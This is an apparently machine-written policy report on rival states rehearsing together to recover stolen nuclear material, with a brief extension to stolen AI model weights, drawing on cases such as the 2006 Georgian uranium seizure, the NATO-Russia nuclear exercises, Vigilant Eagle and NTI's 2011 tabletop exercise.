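# Joint Exercises Between Rivals for Recovering Stolen Dangerous Materials or AI Model Weights

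## What is a joint recovery exercise, and why would rivals hold one?

A joint recovery exercise is a rehearsal in which two or more parties practise getting back something dangerous after a theft. It is one kind of joint response exercise, in which several parties practise handling the same emergency together. Neighbouring fire brigades hold joint response exercises routinely, but rivals do so far less often. "Rivals" here means both hostile governments and AI companies that compete to build the most capable models. When rival governments have rehearsed for a theft, the stolen object was a nuclear weapon or the material for one. The same idea could in principle extend to the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

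Georgia and Russia, already on bad terms, faced a real emergency of this sort in 2006, when a Russian citizen named Oleg Khintsagov tried to sell uranium. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Uranium Smuggling Case*, a Georgian undercover agent posed as the representative of a Muslim buyer from a "serious organization" and persuaded him to bring a sample to Tbilisi. The authorities arrested him and three Georgian accomplices there on 1 February. He was carrying the uranium in a plastic bag in his jacket pocket. Press reports put it at about 100 grams. Georgia later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, that it was 79.5 grams, enriched to 89 percent, and the IAEA added this to its notice *Georgian Authorities Report Seized Illicit Nuclear Material*. That is too little for a bomb, but Khintsagov had offered it as a first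 instalment and claimed to have more. The Georgian interior minister, Vano Merabishvili, recounted this claim in the Arms Control Association's *HEU Smuggling Sting Raises Security Concerns* (2007), but did not know whether to believe it.

Investigators therefore needed to find out whether a larger stock existed and which plant the powder had come from. Neither country could do this well alone, because Georgia had the man and the powder, while Russia had the nuclear plants and the production records that a laboratory could compare with the powder. Analyzing seized material to find out where it was made is called nuclear forensics. Georgia sent small samples to both Russia and the United States.

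The two governments then fell out over the samples. In *Origin of uranium seized in Georgia may never be identified*, a deputy director of the Russian institute that did the analysis complained that Georgia had sent an "insignificant" amount and had never answered a request for more. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Remains in Denial Regarding Existence of Nuclear Bazaar* describes a letter in which a Russian security service confirmed that Georgia supplied samples within about two weeks of the arrest, and did not complain about their size. Perhaps the request for more went by another route. Russian experts had also concluded that the uranium "could have been produced by the Russian nuclear industry" some ten years before. Merabishvili told reporters that the tracing had failed because Russia would not cooperate, and CBS News reported that he made the affair public, a year after the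 arrest, out of frustration. Georgia admitted withholding some information while it looked for other suspects. By early 2007 the two sides had traded accusations in public, relations had reached what RFE/RL's *Georgia* (2007) called a new low, and neither question had been answered.

### The forms an exercise can take

The cheapest form is a tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss how they would respond to a fictional event as it unfolds, but deploy nothing. In May 2011 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, held one for former senior US and Russian officials, which it describes in *Nuclear Smuggling*.

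A field exercise uses real people and equipment on the ground. Britain held one on 23 September 2026 in the far north of Scotland. In the scenario, armed attackers used a deliberate car crash to stop a lorry carrying a flask of nuclear material from the Dounreay site to a railway station. The exercise closed the main road for several hours and kept trains from stopping at the station, and the Civil Nuclear Constabulary and the site's staff spent months planning it, according to the local report in nuclear-news' *Nuclear material theft from Dounreay was scenario for emergency response exercise* (2026). Britain ran this exercise alone. If it had invited a rival's officers to watch, this would have been an observed exercise, in which one side runs its own drill and the other attends as a guest. Watching involves much less than taking part, since the guest makes no decisions. But a visitor sees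 much more at a field exercise than at a discussion, including things the host might prefer to keep to itself.

Diplomats class all of these as confidence-building measures, steps that make a rival's conduct easier to predict without limiting its weapons. The idea dates from the Cold War. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list older examples such as direct telephone lines for nuclear crises and invitations to observe military manoeuvres that might otherwise look like preparations for war. Their paper came out of a workshop that OpenAI ran with the University of California, Berkeley, and its co-authors include staff of competing developers Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The participants listed tabletop exercises and the sharing of incident reports among the measures suitable for AI. They write that states like such measures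 because they are often voluntary, need fewer parties than a treaty, and are easy to change or discard. That also makes it easy for a government that loses interest in an exercise programme to stop taking part.

### What recovery means

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is uranium in which at least 20 percent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235 (IAEA 2026). At high enrichment it can fuel a bomb, and Khintsagov's uranium, enriched to 89 percent, was well into that range. Recovering HEU means regaining custody of it, and because a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place at a time, the thief no longer has it.

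Weights are a computer file, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. Recovering weights therefore means finding the copies, stopping their use and having them deleted. A rival may also get much of a model's ability without the file through distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. To tell whether a suspect model derives from a stolen one, investigators would need model fingerprinting, a set of tests roughly analogous to nuclear forensics.

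Pathogens and toxic chemicals fall between uranium and software. A thief can grow more of a pathogen from a small sample, so recovering the stolen vial may not end the threat. A toxic chemical cannot be grown, so the stolen quantity limits the harm, much as it does with uranium, but the chemical gives off no radiation, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find it.

### Warnings, inspections and aid

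Rival governments also have arrangements that resemble joint exercises but serve different purposes. One is the incident channel, an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious accident or attack. It descends from the crisis telephone lines of the Cold War. A government can use the channel to report that it has lost something, but the two sides still have to settle who searches which port and how large a sample the laboratory needs. Georgia and Russia were in contact within weeks of the arrest, but this helped them little.

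In a joint exercise, both sides are supposed to have the same opponent, and neither is judged on compliance. An arms-control inspection, by contrast, checks whether a state is keeping a promise, so only the inspected state is under suspicion. When IAEA inspectors returned to Iran's Bushehr power plant in August 2025, for example, they went to check whether Iran was keeping its commitments on nuclear material.

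Security aid tries to prevent theft, usually by locking material up or taking it away. In August 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced that it and a Pentagon agency had removed a radioactive cobalt-60 source from a facility in Guatemala, which it described as keeping high-risk material out of the wrong hands (NNSA, 2026). Earlier that year the NNSA had shipped 13.5 kilograms of uranium, enriched above 20 percent, from a disused research reactor in Venezuela to South Carolina. Fox News' *US removes all enriched uranium from Venezuela reactor, ships materials to SC* reports that Venezuelan scientists helped to pack it. But American forces had captured the country's president only months before, so the case is weak evidence of what two rivals of equal standing would agree to. Such aid also needs a donor and a recipient, and it doesn't settle what the two would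 do if a theft happened anyway.

### The argument from shared interest

Why would a state rehearse with a government that it regards as an enemy? The usual answer has three premises:

1. **Outside thief.** Someone other than the two rivals has taken the material.
2. **Shared harm.** Both rivals would suffer if the thief used or sold it.
3. **Mutual need.** Each rival holds information or territory that the other needs for the search.

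If all three hold, each side does better by searching together than by searching alone, even if they dislike each other. The harm can be unequal, as long as it is large enough for each side to justify some effort. One side may also need the other's help more. In the Tbilisi affair, Georgia wanted Russia's knowledge of Russian uranium, while Russia, if it cared to know which of its plants was losing material, wanted a proper sample and whatever Khintsagov had told the police.

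This explains why rivals would cooperate, but the reason to rehearse is that they cannot work out how to cooperate after a theft, when time is short. NTI drew that lesson from its tabletop exercise, where participants met barriers that NTI judged serious enough to delay both governments but possible to remove. The quarrel over the Georgian samples looks like this kind of barrier. Two laboratories could agree ahead of time on a minimum sample size (the Arms Control Association pointed out that a few grams are enough for a full analysis) and a deadline for reply. But Russia may not have much wanted to learn that its own industry was the source, in which case no protocol would have helped. The published accounts fit either explanation, and which one is right matters a lot, because an exercise can fix a clumsy procedure but can do very little if one side doesn't want to cooperate.

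The main drawback of a joint exercise is disclosure. Shoker and colleagues observe that states often avoid security agreements that demand too much transparency about their capabilities. They suggest that rivals in AI could share research on making models safe and keep research on making them stronger private, since the two are separate. This approach seems to fit theft less well, because a developer that wants help spotting its stolen model has to tell the helper something about it.

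### Who the thief is

The argument works best when the thief is a third party with no tie to either government, such as a smuggling ring or a terrorist group. All three premises can hold in this case, though shared harm and mutual need still depend on the facts. Exercise planners generally have this kind of theft in mind.

Cooperation is harder when the thief is a citizen or company of the rival state, because the assumption that the thief is an outsider then partly fails. Khintsagov was Russian, and although nothing in the published accounts suggests that Moscow sent him, a full investigation would have embarrassed it. The harm in his case was still shared, since Russia had its own reasons to fear a terrorist with a bomb. It may not be shared when an AI company in one country copies the weights of a competitor in the other. The copying strengthens the industry of the company's home country,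 whose government might reasonably doubt that it has been harmed.

If the rival state is itself the thief, the assumption that the thief is an outsider is false. So is the assumption that the theft harms both states, because a state that steals a weapon or a model expects to gain from having it. The need for help is no longer mutual either, because the rival already knows where the stolen item is. Worse, any earlier joint exercise will have taught the rival how the victim searches.

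### How often thieves take nuclear material

The best public figures come from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily. It recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most of these incidents are not alarming. Only 14 percent involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. The rest involved other radioactive material, such as the sources in hospital equipment and industrial gauges, or contaminated goods and scrap. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA found a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use in 359 incidents and no link, or probably none, in 3,147. The motive for the remaining 1,120 is unknown.

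Theft is a smaller category still, and the IAEA counted 730 cases over the whole period, including attempts. Almost 55 percent of them, or about 400, happened during authorised transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59 percent of those, or roughly 240 cases. For comparison, the IAEA estimates that 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material travel every year, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

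A loss, unlike a theft, need not be intentional, but an operator who discovers that material is missing often can't tell which has happened. The yearly numbers are modest. *IAEAのインシデント及び不正取引データベース(ITDB)に係る2025年版ファクトシートの概要*, a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, lists 147 incidents reported in 2024, including 20 thefts, eight cases of missing material in which the intent was unclear, and some losses. Eighteen of the thefts involved industrial sources in the two least dangerous of the IAEA's five categories, and ten of those sources were still missing. The authorities recovered the more dangerous sources taken in the other two thefts. This fits an earlier remark by the IAEA (2019) that states recover most dangerous sources because they try hard to, while there is usually no report that weaker ones have been recovered.

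Cases involving material for a bomb are rarer still. Between 1993 and 2018, the IAEA's group of trafficking incidents included 12 with highly enriched uranium (HEU) and two with plutonium, most of them involving grams. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* lists a larger case from 1992, when Russian police found 1.5 kilograms of 90 percent HEU from the Luch research enterprise during an investigation. The most recent kilogram-scale seizure in the IAEA's records was in 1994.

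Thus no kilogram seizures like those in NTI's fictional crisis of 2011 had been reported in the previous 17 years, and none have been reported since. The case for rehearsing such a crisis has to rest mainly on how bad a single theft of that size would be. The record is incomplete, because states report only what they detect and choose to disclose, and the IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded. It has also found signs that some of the small seizures were samples from larger, unsecured stocks, which is how Khintsagov had described the contents of his plastic bag.

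## What have rival states rehearsed together?

Between 2000 and 2013, Russia and Western governments repeatedly watched each other's exercises in defending a nuclear weapon against attackers or dealing with an accident to one. They also held several joint exercises, but for other kinds of emergency, such as the hijacking of an airliner.

### The visit to F. E. Warren

The exchanges over warheads grew out of Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US aid programme that began in 1992 and helped Russia guard its nuclear weapons. William Moon, an American who managed part of the programme, has described two of these exchanges first-hand. He believes both countries would gain from more of them, so his account may be biased, though he is frank about what went wrong.

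Moon's *2000 Russian Ministry of Defense Visit to Francis E. Warren Air Force Base* (Stimson Center, 2020) traces the visit to delays in fencing Russia's warhead storage sites. The programme had supplied 123 kilometres of security fencing, but Russian crews were putting up only about 20 kilometres a year. American officials could legally pay for faster work only if they had some way to check it, and Russian law kept Americans out of the sites. To keep the talks going, they invited General Igor Valynkin to see an American site. He headed the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian Defence Ministry that guards nuclear weapons.

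Valynkin arrived on 30 July 2000 and visited F. E. Warren, a missile base in Wyoming. His hosts showed him their warhead convoys, and he compared them with Russia's, which travelled longer routes and took fire and recovery vehicles with them. The Air Force could instead call on the base or nearby towns. The hosts then staged a break-in by two people playing protesters, who cut through the outer fence. The guards let them enter, then arrested them peacefully. Valynkin had expected terrorists and asked, "Why aren't you shooting them?" The Americans explained that protesters were the more likely threat and, by Moon's account, largely dismissed his comments. A mock gun battle with laser equipment went badly because the sensors did not detect the lasers properly.

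The tensest moment came at a storage bunker that the Air Force had cleared Valynkin to visit but not enter. He pressed to go in, pointing out that an American general had already visited a Russian bunker. The two sides stood there for about half an hour until the senior American officer telephoned Washington and got permission.

Some of the Russian officers complained afterwards that the demonstrations had been one-sided and that the Air Force leaders had not seemed very interested in their comments. Any exercise with observers carries this risk, because the host learns from its guests only if it asks for their views.

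### Accident 2002

Two years later, Russia hosted "Accident 2002". Moon's *2002 Russian Ministry of Defense Nuclear Security Exercise* describes it as the first live exercise in which Americans could see how Russia would respond to an attack on its nuclear weapons.

Ten years of equipment deliveries led to the invitation. The United States sent a first consignment, of armoured blankets, in 1992. Two agreements with the Russian Defence Ministry followed in 1995, and under them the programme supplied 100 "supercontainers", which protect a warhead from fire and small-arms bullets. They also make a warhead very hard to steal from a train, because lifting the one-ton lid takes a huge crane. The programme then supplied fire engines and emergency trucks packed with jacks, detectors and cutting tools. The Americans bought Russian-built equipment where they could, so that Russian crews could maintain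 it. Over seven years they delivered enough for a response group in each of 16 regions. Critics in the United States objected that this was more equipment than the entire American inventory held.

The 1995 agreement also gave American officials the right to check that the Russians were using the equipment as intended. The Russians could have met this obligation by showing them the trucks in a garage, but they invited a small team to see the trucks at work. The Americans therefore came partly as auditors, and the event combined security aid, an inspection of that aid, and an observed exercise.

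The team consisted of Moon, his interpreter, a project manager, a nuclear security expert from the Pentagon and an officer from the Moscow embassy. They travelled to Komsomolsk-on-Amur in the Russian Far East, wondering whether they would get a first look at a warhead storage site, since Russia was only just opening these to the programme's staff. Instead, their hosts drove them through the forest and down a dirt road to an open field. Moon concluded that the Russians could host them only because the field was neither a nuclear weapons site nor a military base. Visitors could watch the response to an attack there without learning where the fences and guard posts stood at any real site.

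About 1,000 troops had moved into the forest for a month, cut down trees and set up three camps across more than 20 square miles. The camps had generators downwind of the tents, and areas where soldiers could listen to soothing music or see a counsellor. The troops had been working through the scenarios for three weeks when the Americans arrived.

In the first of four scenarios, terrorists attacked a road convoy, and an explosion overturned a truck and set fire to a real supercontainer with a simulated warhead inside. Crews put out the fire, assessed the damage to the warhead, righted the truck and pulled everything clear. The container held, and the Americans wondered whether their hosts were also testing its fire protection.

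The second scenario had a truck blown off a bridge into a small lake. The crews did not know how deep the water was and could see nothing through the mud. Divers with detection equipment examined the damage underwater, and the crews towed out the truck with its container. Moon supposes that even finding the truck was difficult the first time they tried.

In the scenario, terrorists then seized a weapons storage bunker. Negotiations ended with a conventional explosion that scattered radioactive material from a weapon across the area. The troops set up tents and washing areas for the survivors, played by other soldiers.

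Only the last scenario was a recovery in the strict sense. In it, terrorists intercepted a convoy and captured its warhead, and a response force with helicopters and tanks defeated them and took it back. The Russians later gave the Americans a film of parts of the other three scenarios, but it leaves out the recapture because active-duty response forces and their equipment took part. Moscow let five Americans see how those forces fought but was evidently unwilling to put it on film.

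The visitors saw that Russia had trained crews and that the American equipment worked, which they could not have learned from visiting a garage. But the troops had practiced the scenarios for three weeks, and Moon was a guest and supplier, so his account is weak evidence of how they would have done in a surprise attack. It is also not evidence of whether Russians and Americans could have worked side by side. Moon's team imagined that afterwards, and thought the Russian unit in the Far East could respond to a nuclear accident in North Korea sooner than any American team and just as effectively, but he does not report that anyone rehearsed it.

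The Americans responded by inviting the Russians to an exercise at F. E. Warren the next year. Moon does not say whether they came, but Russian officers did return to the base later. The U.S. Air Force's *Russian delegation tours F.E. Warren* describes a tour, with no exercise, on 8 April, apparently in 2005, since it mentions a nuclear security agreement the two countries had reached in February. The visitors saw the defences against terrorist attack and discussed how the Air Force screens the physical and mental health of the people who guard its weapons.

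### The four NATO-Russia demonstrations

Observed exercises became a series in 2004. The four nuclear powers in the NATO-Russia Council, a forum for consultation between the alliance and Moscow, took turns inviting the council's group of nuclear experts to observe.

Russia went first, with "Avaria 2004" (*avaria* is Russian for accident), from 3 to 5 August on a testing ground near Olenegorsk in the Murmansk region. According to NATO (2004), more than 1,000 people took part and 50 experts from 17 NATO countries and NATO headquarters watched. Mock terrorists attacked truck and rail convoys to capture a nuclear weapon, and the guards had to hold them off until a larger force arrived with helicopters and armoured vehicles. Kohlmeier (2004), in *Russia Holds Nuclear Terror Drills*, adds that the guards did not know in advance when, where or with what weapons the attack would come. The Russians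 also tested the containers under fire from grenade launchers, anti-tank mines and automatic weapons. In the second part, divers recovered a mock weapon from a vehicle that had gone into a lake, much as they had two years before.

A Russian Defence Ministry spokesman told reporters that NATO experts were coming for the first time, according to Interfax's *NATO experts to observe Russian exercise in coping with nuclear disaster* (2004). That is compatible with Moon's visit in 2002, because he came under a bilateral American programme. Kohlmeier makes the broader claim that Russia had never before invited outsiders to such an exercise, which cannot be right if Moon attended one in 2002.

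Publicity was part of the purpose of Avaria 2004. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, presented the result as proof that Russia guarded its arsenal well and called reports to the contrary a myth. He also complained that Western countries had delivered only a small amount of the aid they had promised. A host that wants to make such a point has good reason to choose a scenario it can win. In this exercise the guards cornered the terrorists and kept the weapons safe, so nobody practised recovering a stolen weapon.

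Britain followed on 14 and 15 September 2005 with "Senator 05", at a military site near Edinburgh. NATO (2005) reports that it involved over 700 people, including about 200 servicemen and 100 people from local government and the emergency services. Nearly 60 foreign experts watched. The scenario was an accident in which an engine fell off an aircraft in flight and landed on a vehicle carrying a nuclear weapon. The vehicle then crashed on a busy road and threw the weapon out. Guy Roberts, the NATO official responsible for policy on weapons of mass destruction, conceded in an interview with NATO (2005) that this was "a very fantastic scenario". He also said that the exercise was entirely British, with seven Russians among the observers.

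Roberts reported that the Russians learned how well police, fire crews and other civilian services could work with the armed forces in a nuclear emergency. They had not seen this before and commented on it repeatedly. He was equally pleased that the British had answered every question. Because his job was to promote the exercise, his account of the Russians' reactions is weaker evidence than a Russian report would be, but the observation about civilian services is specific enough to be credible.

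The United States held its exercise, "CAPEX 06", near Cheyenne, Wyoming, from 20 to 22 June 2006. It rehearsed the response to a road accident involving a nuclear weapon convoy. According to NATO, about 45 experts watched staff of the Departments of Energy and Defense work with local police, firefighters and medics to secure the weapon's components and limit the consequences. France held the last exercise, "DENUX 07", at the Avord military airfield on 20 and 21 March 2007. It simulated an aircraft accident that struck a weapon convoy, and about 60 experts attended (NATO, 2007). In December 2007, more than 50 officials and experts met in a seminar to discuss the lessons of the exercises and of past nuclear accidents. NATO (2007) dates the exercises from 2004 to 2007.

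Only Russia's scenario included a thief. The three Western hosts rehearsed accidents that damaged a weapon. The series therefore has much less to do with stolen weapons than its origins in Avaria 2004 might suggest. Perhaps each host addressed the worry it heard most often. Critics abroad doubted that Russia could keep its warheads from terrorists, while Roberts spoke of reassuring the public in countries where warheads travel by road.

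### Training side by side in St Petersburg

From 22 to 25 June 2004, six weeks before Avaria, NATO ran "Kaliningrad 2004", in which the alliance, Russia and partner countries tested how they would jointly respond to a disaster (NATO, 2004). It was a field exercise with a strategic-level component, and everyone there participated.

Emergency responders from America's NNSA and Russia's atomic energy agency, Rosatom, also trained together in St Petersburg from 29 October to 2 November 2007. NNSA's *U.S. and Russia Jointly Conduct Field Training for Radiological Emergency Response* (2007) calls this their first joint field training. It followed from an agreement that Presidents Bush and Putin signed at Bratislava in 2005. The responders studied the theory of radiation detection, the use of detectors and the handling of terrorist incidents, and did two short exercises on the spread of radioactive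 material. On the last day they rehearsed a whole emergency, from the first alert through planning and sending teams into the field to the end of the event.

The purpose was to have a combined operation ready in case an incident called for an international response, and the Americans invited a Russian team to the United States for a second round. This is much closer to a joint response exercise than anything in the NATO-Russia series. But in the two short exercises the material had already spread, so the responders were measuring and containing it, not looking for a thief. The exercises also involved no warhead or secret site.

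### The Global Initiative

The widest programme was the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership that the United States and Russia launched in July 2006 and chaired together. It grew from 13 countries at its first meeting to 90. One of its founding principles was to improve the search for and confiscation of unlawfully held nuclear material. But Erästö and Herbach (2016), in *Ten Years of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, point out that its activities left out the military nuclear materials and facilities of states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both chairs belonged to the treaty, so the programme excluded stolen Russian and American warheads from the start.

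Within those limits, the initiative covered several of the steps that had gone wrong between Georgia and Russia. NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* lists the events year by year. In May 2012 Australia hosted "Iron Koala", where 79 delegates from 24 countries discussed how to share information during a smuggling case. A 2014 workshop in Malaysia combined training in nuclear forensics with a tabletop exercise. In 2015 the Netherlands staged a mock trial to prepare laboratory experts to testify about seized material. Hungary's "Fierce Falcon" of April 2018 came closest to this report's subject. It dealt with an actual or attempted theft of radiological material, but it was a workshop. Russia hosted "Guardian 2012", an exercise on detection and counter-terrorism.

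The partnership also held field exercises, although it is often unclear who did what in them. The first took place in Kazakhstan in June 2008, according to the U.S. State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2008*. In the scenario, terrorists seized a nuclear facility on the outskirts of Almaty, and security forces had to respond. NTI writes that Kazakhstan conducted this exercise with eight other states, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Kazakhstan's Armed Forces Look for Western "Approval"* (2008) calls it an internal exercise. Both could be true if the other states sent observers or planners. That October, Spain held an emergency exercise in Ávila with 150 participants from 19 countries, and NNSA's *United States Showcases Nuclear Emergency Response Capabilities* (2008) reports that American officials from four departments and agencies attended.

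The roles were clearer in an earlier exercise with almost the same name as the Kazakh one. In September 2006, Armenian special forces and those of Russia's Federal Security Service practiced storming the Armenian nuclear power plant together to free hostages from terrorists, according to *Atom-AntiTerror 2006 Exercise Over in Armenia* (2006). Armenia and Russia were allies. Russia's rivals attended only as observers, among representatives of the G8, a group of large economies that then included both the United States and Russia.

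Erästö and Herbach judged that the Initiative's strengths were its practical approach and its attention to material that had already escaped control. They also found that participation in its activities was limited and that nobody monitored what its partners could do. So even a long list of events does not show that the two chairs could have run a search together. The partnership suspended its official meetings in 2022.

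### Vigilant Eagle and the handover at the border

When a stolen object crosses a border, responsibility for it has to pass from one country to another. "Vigilant Eagle" practised this more thoroughly than any other exercise between Russia and the West. It rehearsed the handover of a hijacked airliner between the Russian air force and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), through which the United States and Canada jointly watch their airspace. *Vigilant Eagle continues closer U.S.-Russian cooperation* (Miles, 2013) traces the series to a 2003 agreement between the American and Russian presidents, but the first exercise came only in 2008.

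*'Vigilant Eagle' tests NORAD, Russian response* (Humphreys, 2010) describes the first exercise with real aircraft, held in August 2010. A small jet, standing in for a Boeing 757, took off from Anchorage for the Russian Far East and signalled an emergency five minutes later. American air traffic controllers asked NORAD for help. NORAD sent a radar aircraft to direct the pursuit and two fighters to intercept the jet, and it notified the Russians because the route led into their airspace. At an agreed point halfway across the Pacific, the crew of the American radar aircraft spoke directly to their Russian counterparts and handed over control. Two Russian fighters then joined the jet, which landed safely after six hours. The next day the parties flew the exercise in the opposite direction, so that each side practised both handing over control and taking it.

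The weakness in this procedure was that only radar followed the airliner after the first country's fighters left and before the second country's arrived. In August 2013, Canadian and Russian fighters closed this gap by meeting in the air and handing over the escort by sight, for the first time in the series. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *NORAD, Russia Hope to Build on Vigilant Eagle 13 Successes* (2013), the Canadian general André Viens says this gave them complete control over an aircraft in trouble as it flew between the countries. The parties had first tested the principles in 2012, in a command-post exercise with no aircraft. Relations between Washington and Moscow were strained by then, but Viens said nobody had ever discussed cancelling, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian and NORAD Forces Unite for Exercise* (2013).

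Some of this would carry over to police forces handing a uranium smuggler from one to the other. Each side would need to know whom to call, what to tell them, where its own responsibility ended and how to keep the suspect in view during the handover. Repetition also helped, since the direct handover of 2013 built on simpler versions that had already worked.

Vigilant Eagle left out the harder part of responding to a theft, which is finding what was stolen and getting both governments to agree on what they are following. The airliner signalled its own emergency, radar could follow it, and the organisers had fixed the meeting point beforehand. Police searching for a smuggler with uranium in his jacket would have no distress signal, radar track or known meeting point to help them.

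### Crimson Rider

*Partnered again* (Orland, 2011) reports that Vigilant Eagle's 2011 round ran from 5 to 9 August. On the final day of that round, a different Russian delegation was at F. E. Warren for the start of "Crimson Rider", which lasted until 11 August.

Before the event, DefenceTalk relayed a US State Department announcement of "joint nuclear security drills" at Camp Guernsey, Wyoming. The drills would involve a vehicle for transporting warheads, and Russian and American servicemen would train together against home-made bombs. The event did take place, but the visitors had a smaller role in the base's own account. Ingalsbe (2011), in *Russian Delegation visits 20th Air Force, 90th Missile Wing*, writes that the Russians toured several facilities and observed how the Americans protected them against attack. A U.S. Air Force photograph caption, *Crimson Rider*, describes the event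 as a "security demonstration" about nuclear weapons in transport. On this evidence, the Russians watched Crimson Rider rather than training in it, though these texts may have left out some joint training at Camp Guernsey.

The Air Force may have shown its convoy security to a Russian military intelligence officer, which is a risk of inviting a rival. Both Air Force texts give the post of the senior visitor, Brigadier General Vladimir Iskulov, in garbled Russian that contains the words for "main intelligence". This may equally be a translator's mistake for the operations staff. Iskulov praised his hosts warmly and said that the Russians would wait for them in Russia.

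The plan was to hold a similar exchange and demonstration in Russia in 2013. Russia did hold a large exercise on nuclear weapon accidents that year at Olenegorsk-2, with 2,000 people, 140 vehicles, robots and drones. BarentsObserver's *Nuclear emergency exercise in Murmansk Oblast* (2013) describes it as Russia's largest of the kind since 2004 but mentions no foreign guests, so it is uncertain whether the Americans ever got their return visit.

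### How many were joint?

It is safer to judge whether an exercise was joint by who performed the tasks than by how it was described. Moon speaks of a chance to "participate" in Accident 2002, although he watched it from a field. The State Department announced joint drills, but the event seems to have been a demonstration.

| Date | Exercise | Who acted | Guests from the other side | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
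| July–August 2000 | F. E. Warren visit | United States | Russians | Break-in at a missile base |
| 2002 | Accident 2002 | Russia | Five Americans | Attacks on convoys and a bunker; recapture of a warhead |
| June 2004 | Kaliningrad 2004 | NATO, Russia and partners | None; both sides acted | Disaster |
| August 2004 | Avaria 2004 | Russia | NATO experts | Attack on convoys; weapon under water |
| September 2005 | Senator 05 | Britain | Seven Russians | Convoy accident |
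| June 2006 | CAPEX 06 | United States | Russians | Convoy accident |
| March 2007 | DENUX 07 | France | Russians | Convoy accident |
| October–November 2007 | St Petersburg training | United States and Russia | None; both sides acted | Spread of radioactive material |
| 2008–2013 | Vigilant Eagle, five rounds | NORAD and Russia | None; both sides acted | Hijacked airliner |
| August 2011 | Crimson Rider | United States | Russians | Security of warheads in transport |

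Three of these ten entries were joint operations and seven were demonstrations to guests. Counting each round of Vigilant Eagle separately gives seven of each. Including the Global Initiative's events would change the proportion again, but their membership varied and the reports seldom identify which countries only attended.

The exercises divide much more clearly by subject. All seven demonstrations concerned nuclear weapons or the bases that hold them, and none of the joint operations did. Accident 2002 was the only exercise in which attackers got hold of a weapon that then had to be recovered, and the Americans only watched. The closest the two countries came to working through a case of stolen bomb material together was NTI's 2011 tabletop exercise.

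Secrecy is the obvious explanation. Governments guard the details of warheads and the tactics of the troops who protect them, but an exercise with an airliner exposes no such secrets. The events of August 2011 fit this well. Political relations can hardly have changed in the few days between the two countries' joint flight over the Bering Sea and their return to being host and guest in Wyoming.

But need explains the pattern about as well as secrecy does. An airliner flying from Alaska to Russia requires both air forces, while the United States can handle a road accident near Cheyenne without Russian help. A warhead stolen in one country and carried into another would distinguish between the two explanations, because secrecy would discourage the governments from cooperating just when they needed each other. None of the field exercises in the table had that scenario.

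Every entry also has Russia on one side, and none involved the theft of a pathogen or a toxic chemical. Extending the pattern to China and the United States, or to India and Pakistan, would be rash. China attended the Global Initiative's first meeting in 2006 and India hosted one of its working meetings in 2017, but taking part in a partnership of some 90 countries is much easier than letting a rival watch soldiers practise recapturing a warhead.

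## What did the 2011 American and Russian uranium exercise show?

In May 2011 Americans and Russians met in Moscow for a day to work through a case that the field exercises had left out. In the scenario, smugglers were carrying bomb material across borders, and both countries needed to know where it came from. The participants quickly agreed that their governments should cooperate. They had much more trouble with the details, such as who would call whom, who would hand over uranium samples and what to tell the public. Treaties already obliged the two countries to help each other, but nobody had settled how they would do it.

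### The players and the plot

*Avoiding Catastrophic Terrorism* (2011), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which organised the exercise, is the fullest account. Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chaired the organisation, and Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister who sat on its board, led eight Americans and six Russians through the one-day exercise. The Americans included a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a former acting head of US customs and a former homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush. The Russians included General Evgeny Maslin, who had once run the 12th Main Directorate, the warhead-guarding force whose later chief visited F. E. Warren in 2000. Nearly all the officials had left government, though one Russian was still advising the head of Rosatom. Each team also had a journalist, and a few government observers from both countries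 watched.

The participants spoke as themselves and advised their own governments, rather than playing roles such as president or customs chief. At the start of each of three phases, the organisers gave them mock intelligence briefings and television news. The two teams discussed these separately and then met to compare their advice.

In the first phase, which covers 24 hours, Russian and Tajik personnel stop 8 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) metal at the Afghan-Tajik border and arrest two men, who claim it was bound for the United States and that two other shipments have already gone. Russia passes this on to American liaison officers. By the end of the day, the American and Russian presidents have set up a Joint Action Group.

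In the second phase, days two to four, the US Navy acts on the Russian warning, boards a ship in the Mediterranean and finds another 8 kilograms. Two more suspects name New York as the destination and mention earlier shipments. The news leaks to the American media within hours. People hoard food and cash, and miles-long traffic jams block the roads out of major cities.

The third phase begins after two weeks. Both governments have determined that the uranium came from neither of them but most likely from another country's weapons programme, though they can't establish which country's. Further questioning suggests that the suspects' claims about more material were implausible. The presidents ask the Joint Action Group how to do better next time.

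### Twelve kilograms

Nunn and Ivanov put the enrichment of the first shipment at 75 percent or more. At 75 percent, each 8-kilogram shipment held 6 kilograms of uranium-235, so the two seizures held 12. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material at which one can no longer rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. For HEU it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which means about 33 kilograms of HEU at 75 percent enrichment. The two seizures came to 48 percent of that amount. The exercise report mistakenly gives the significant quantity as 25 kilograms of HEU.

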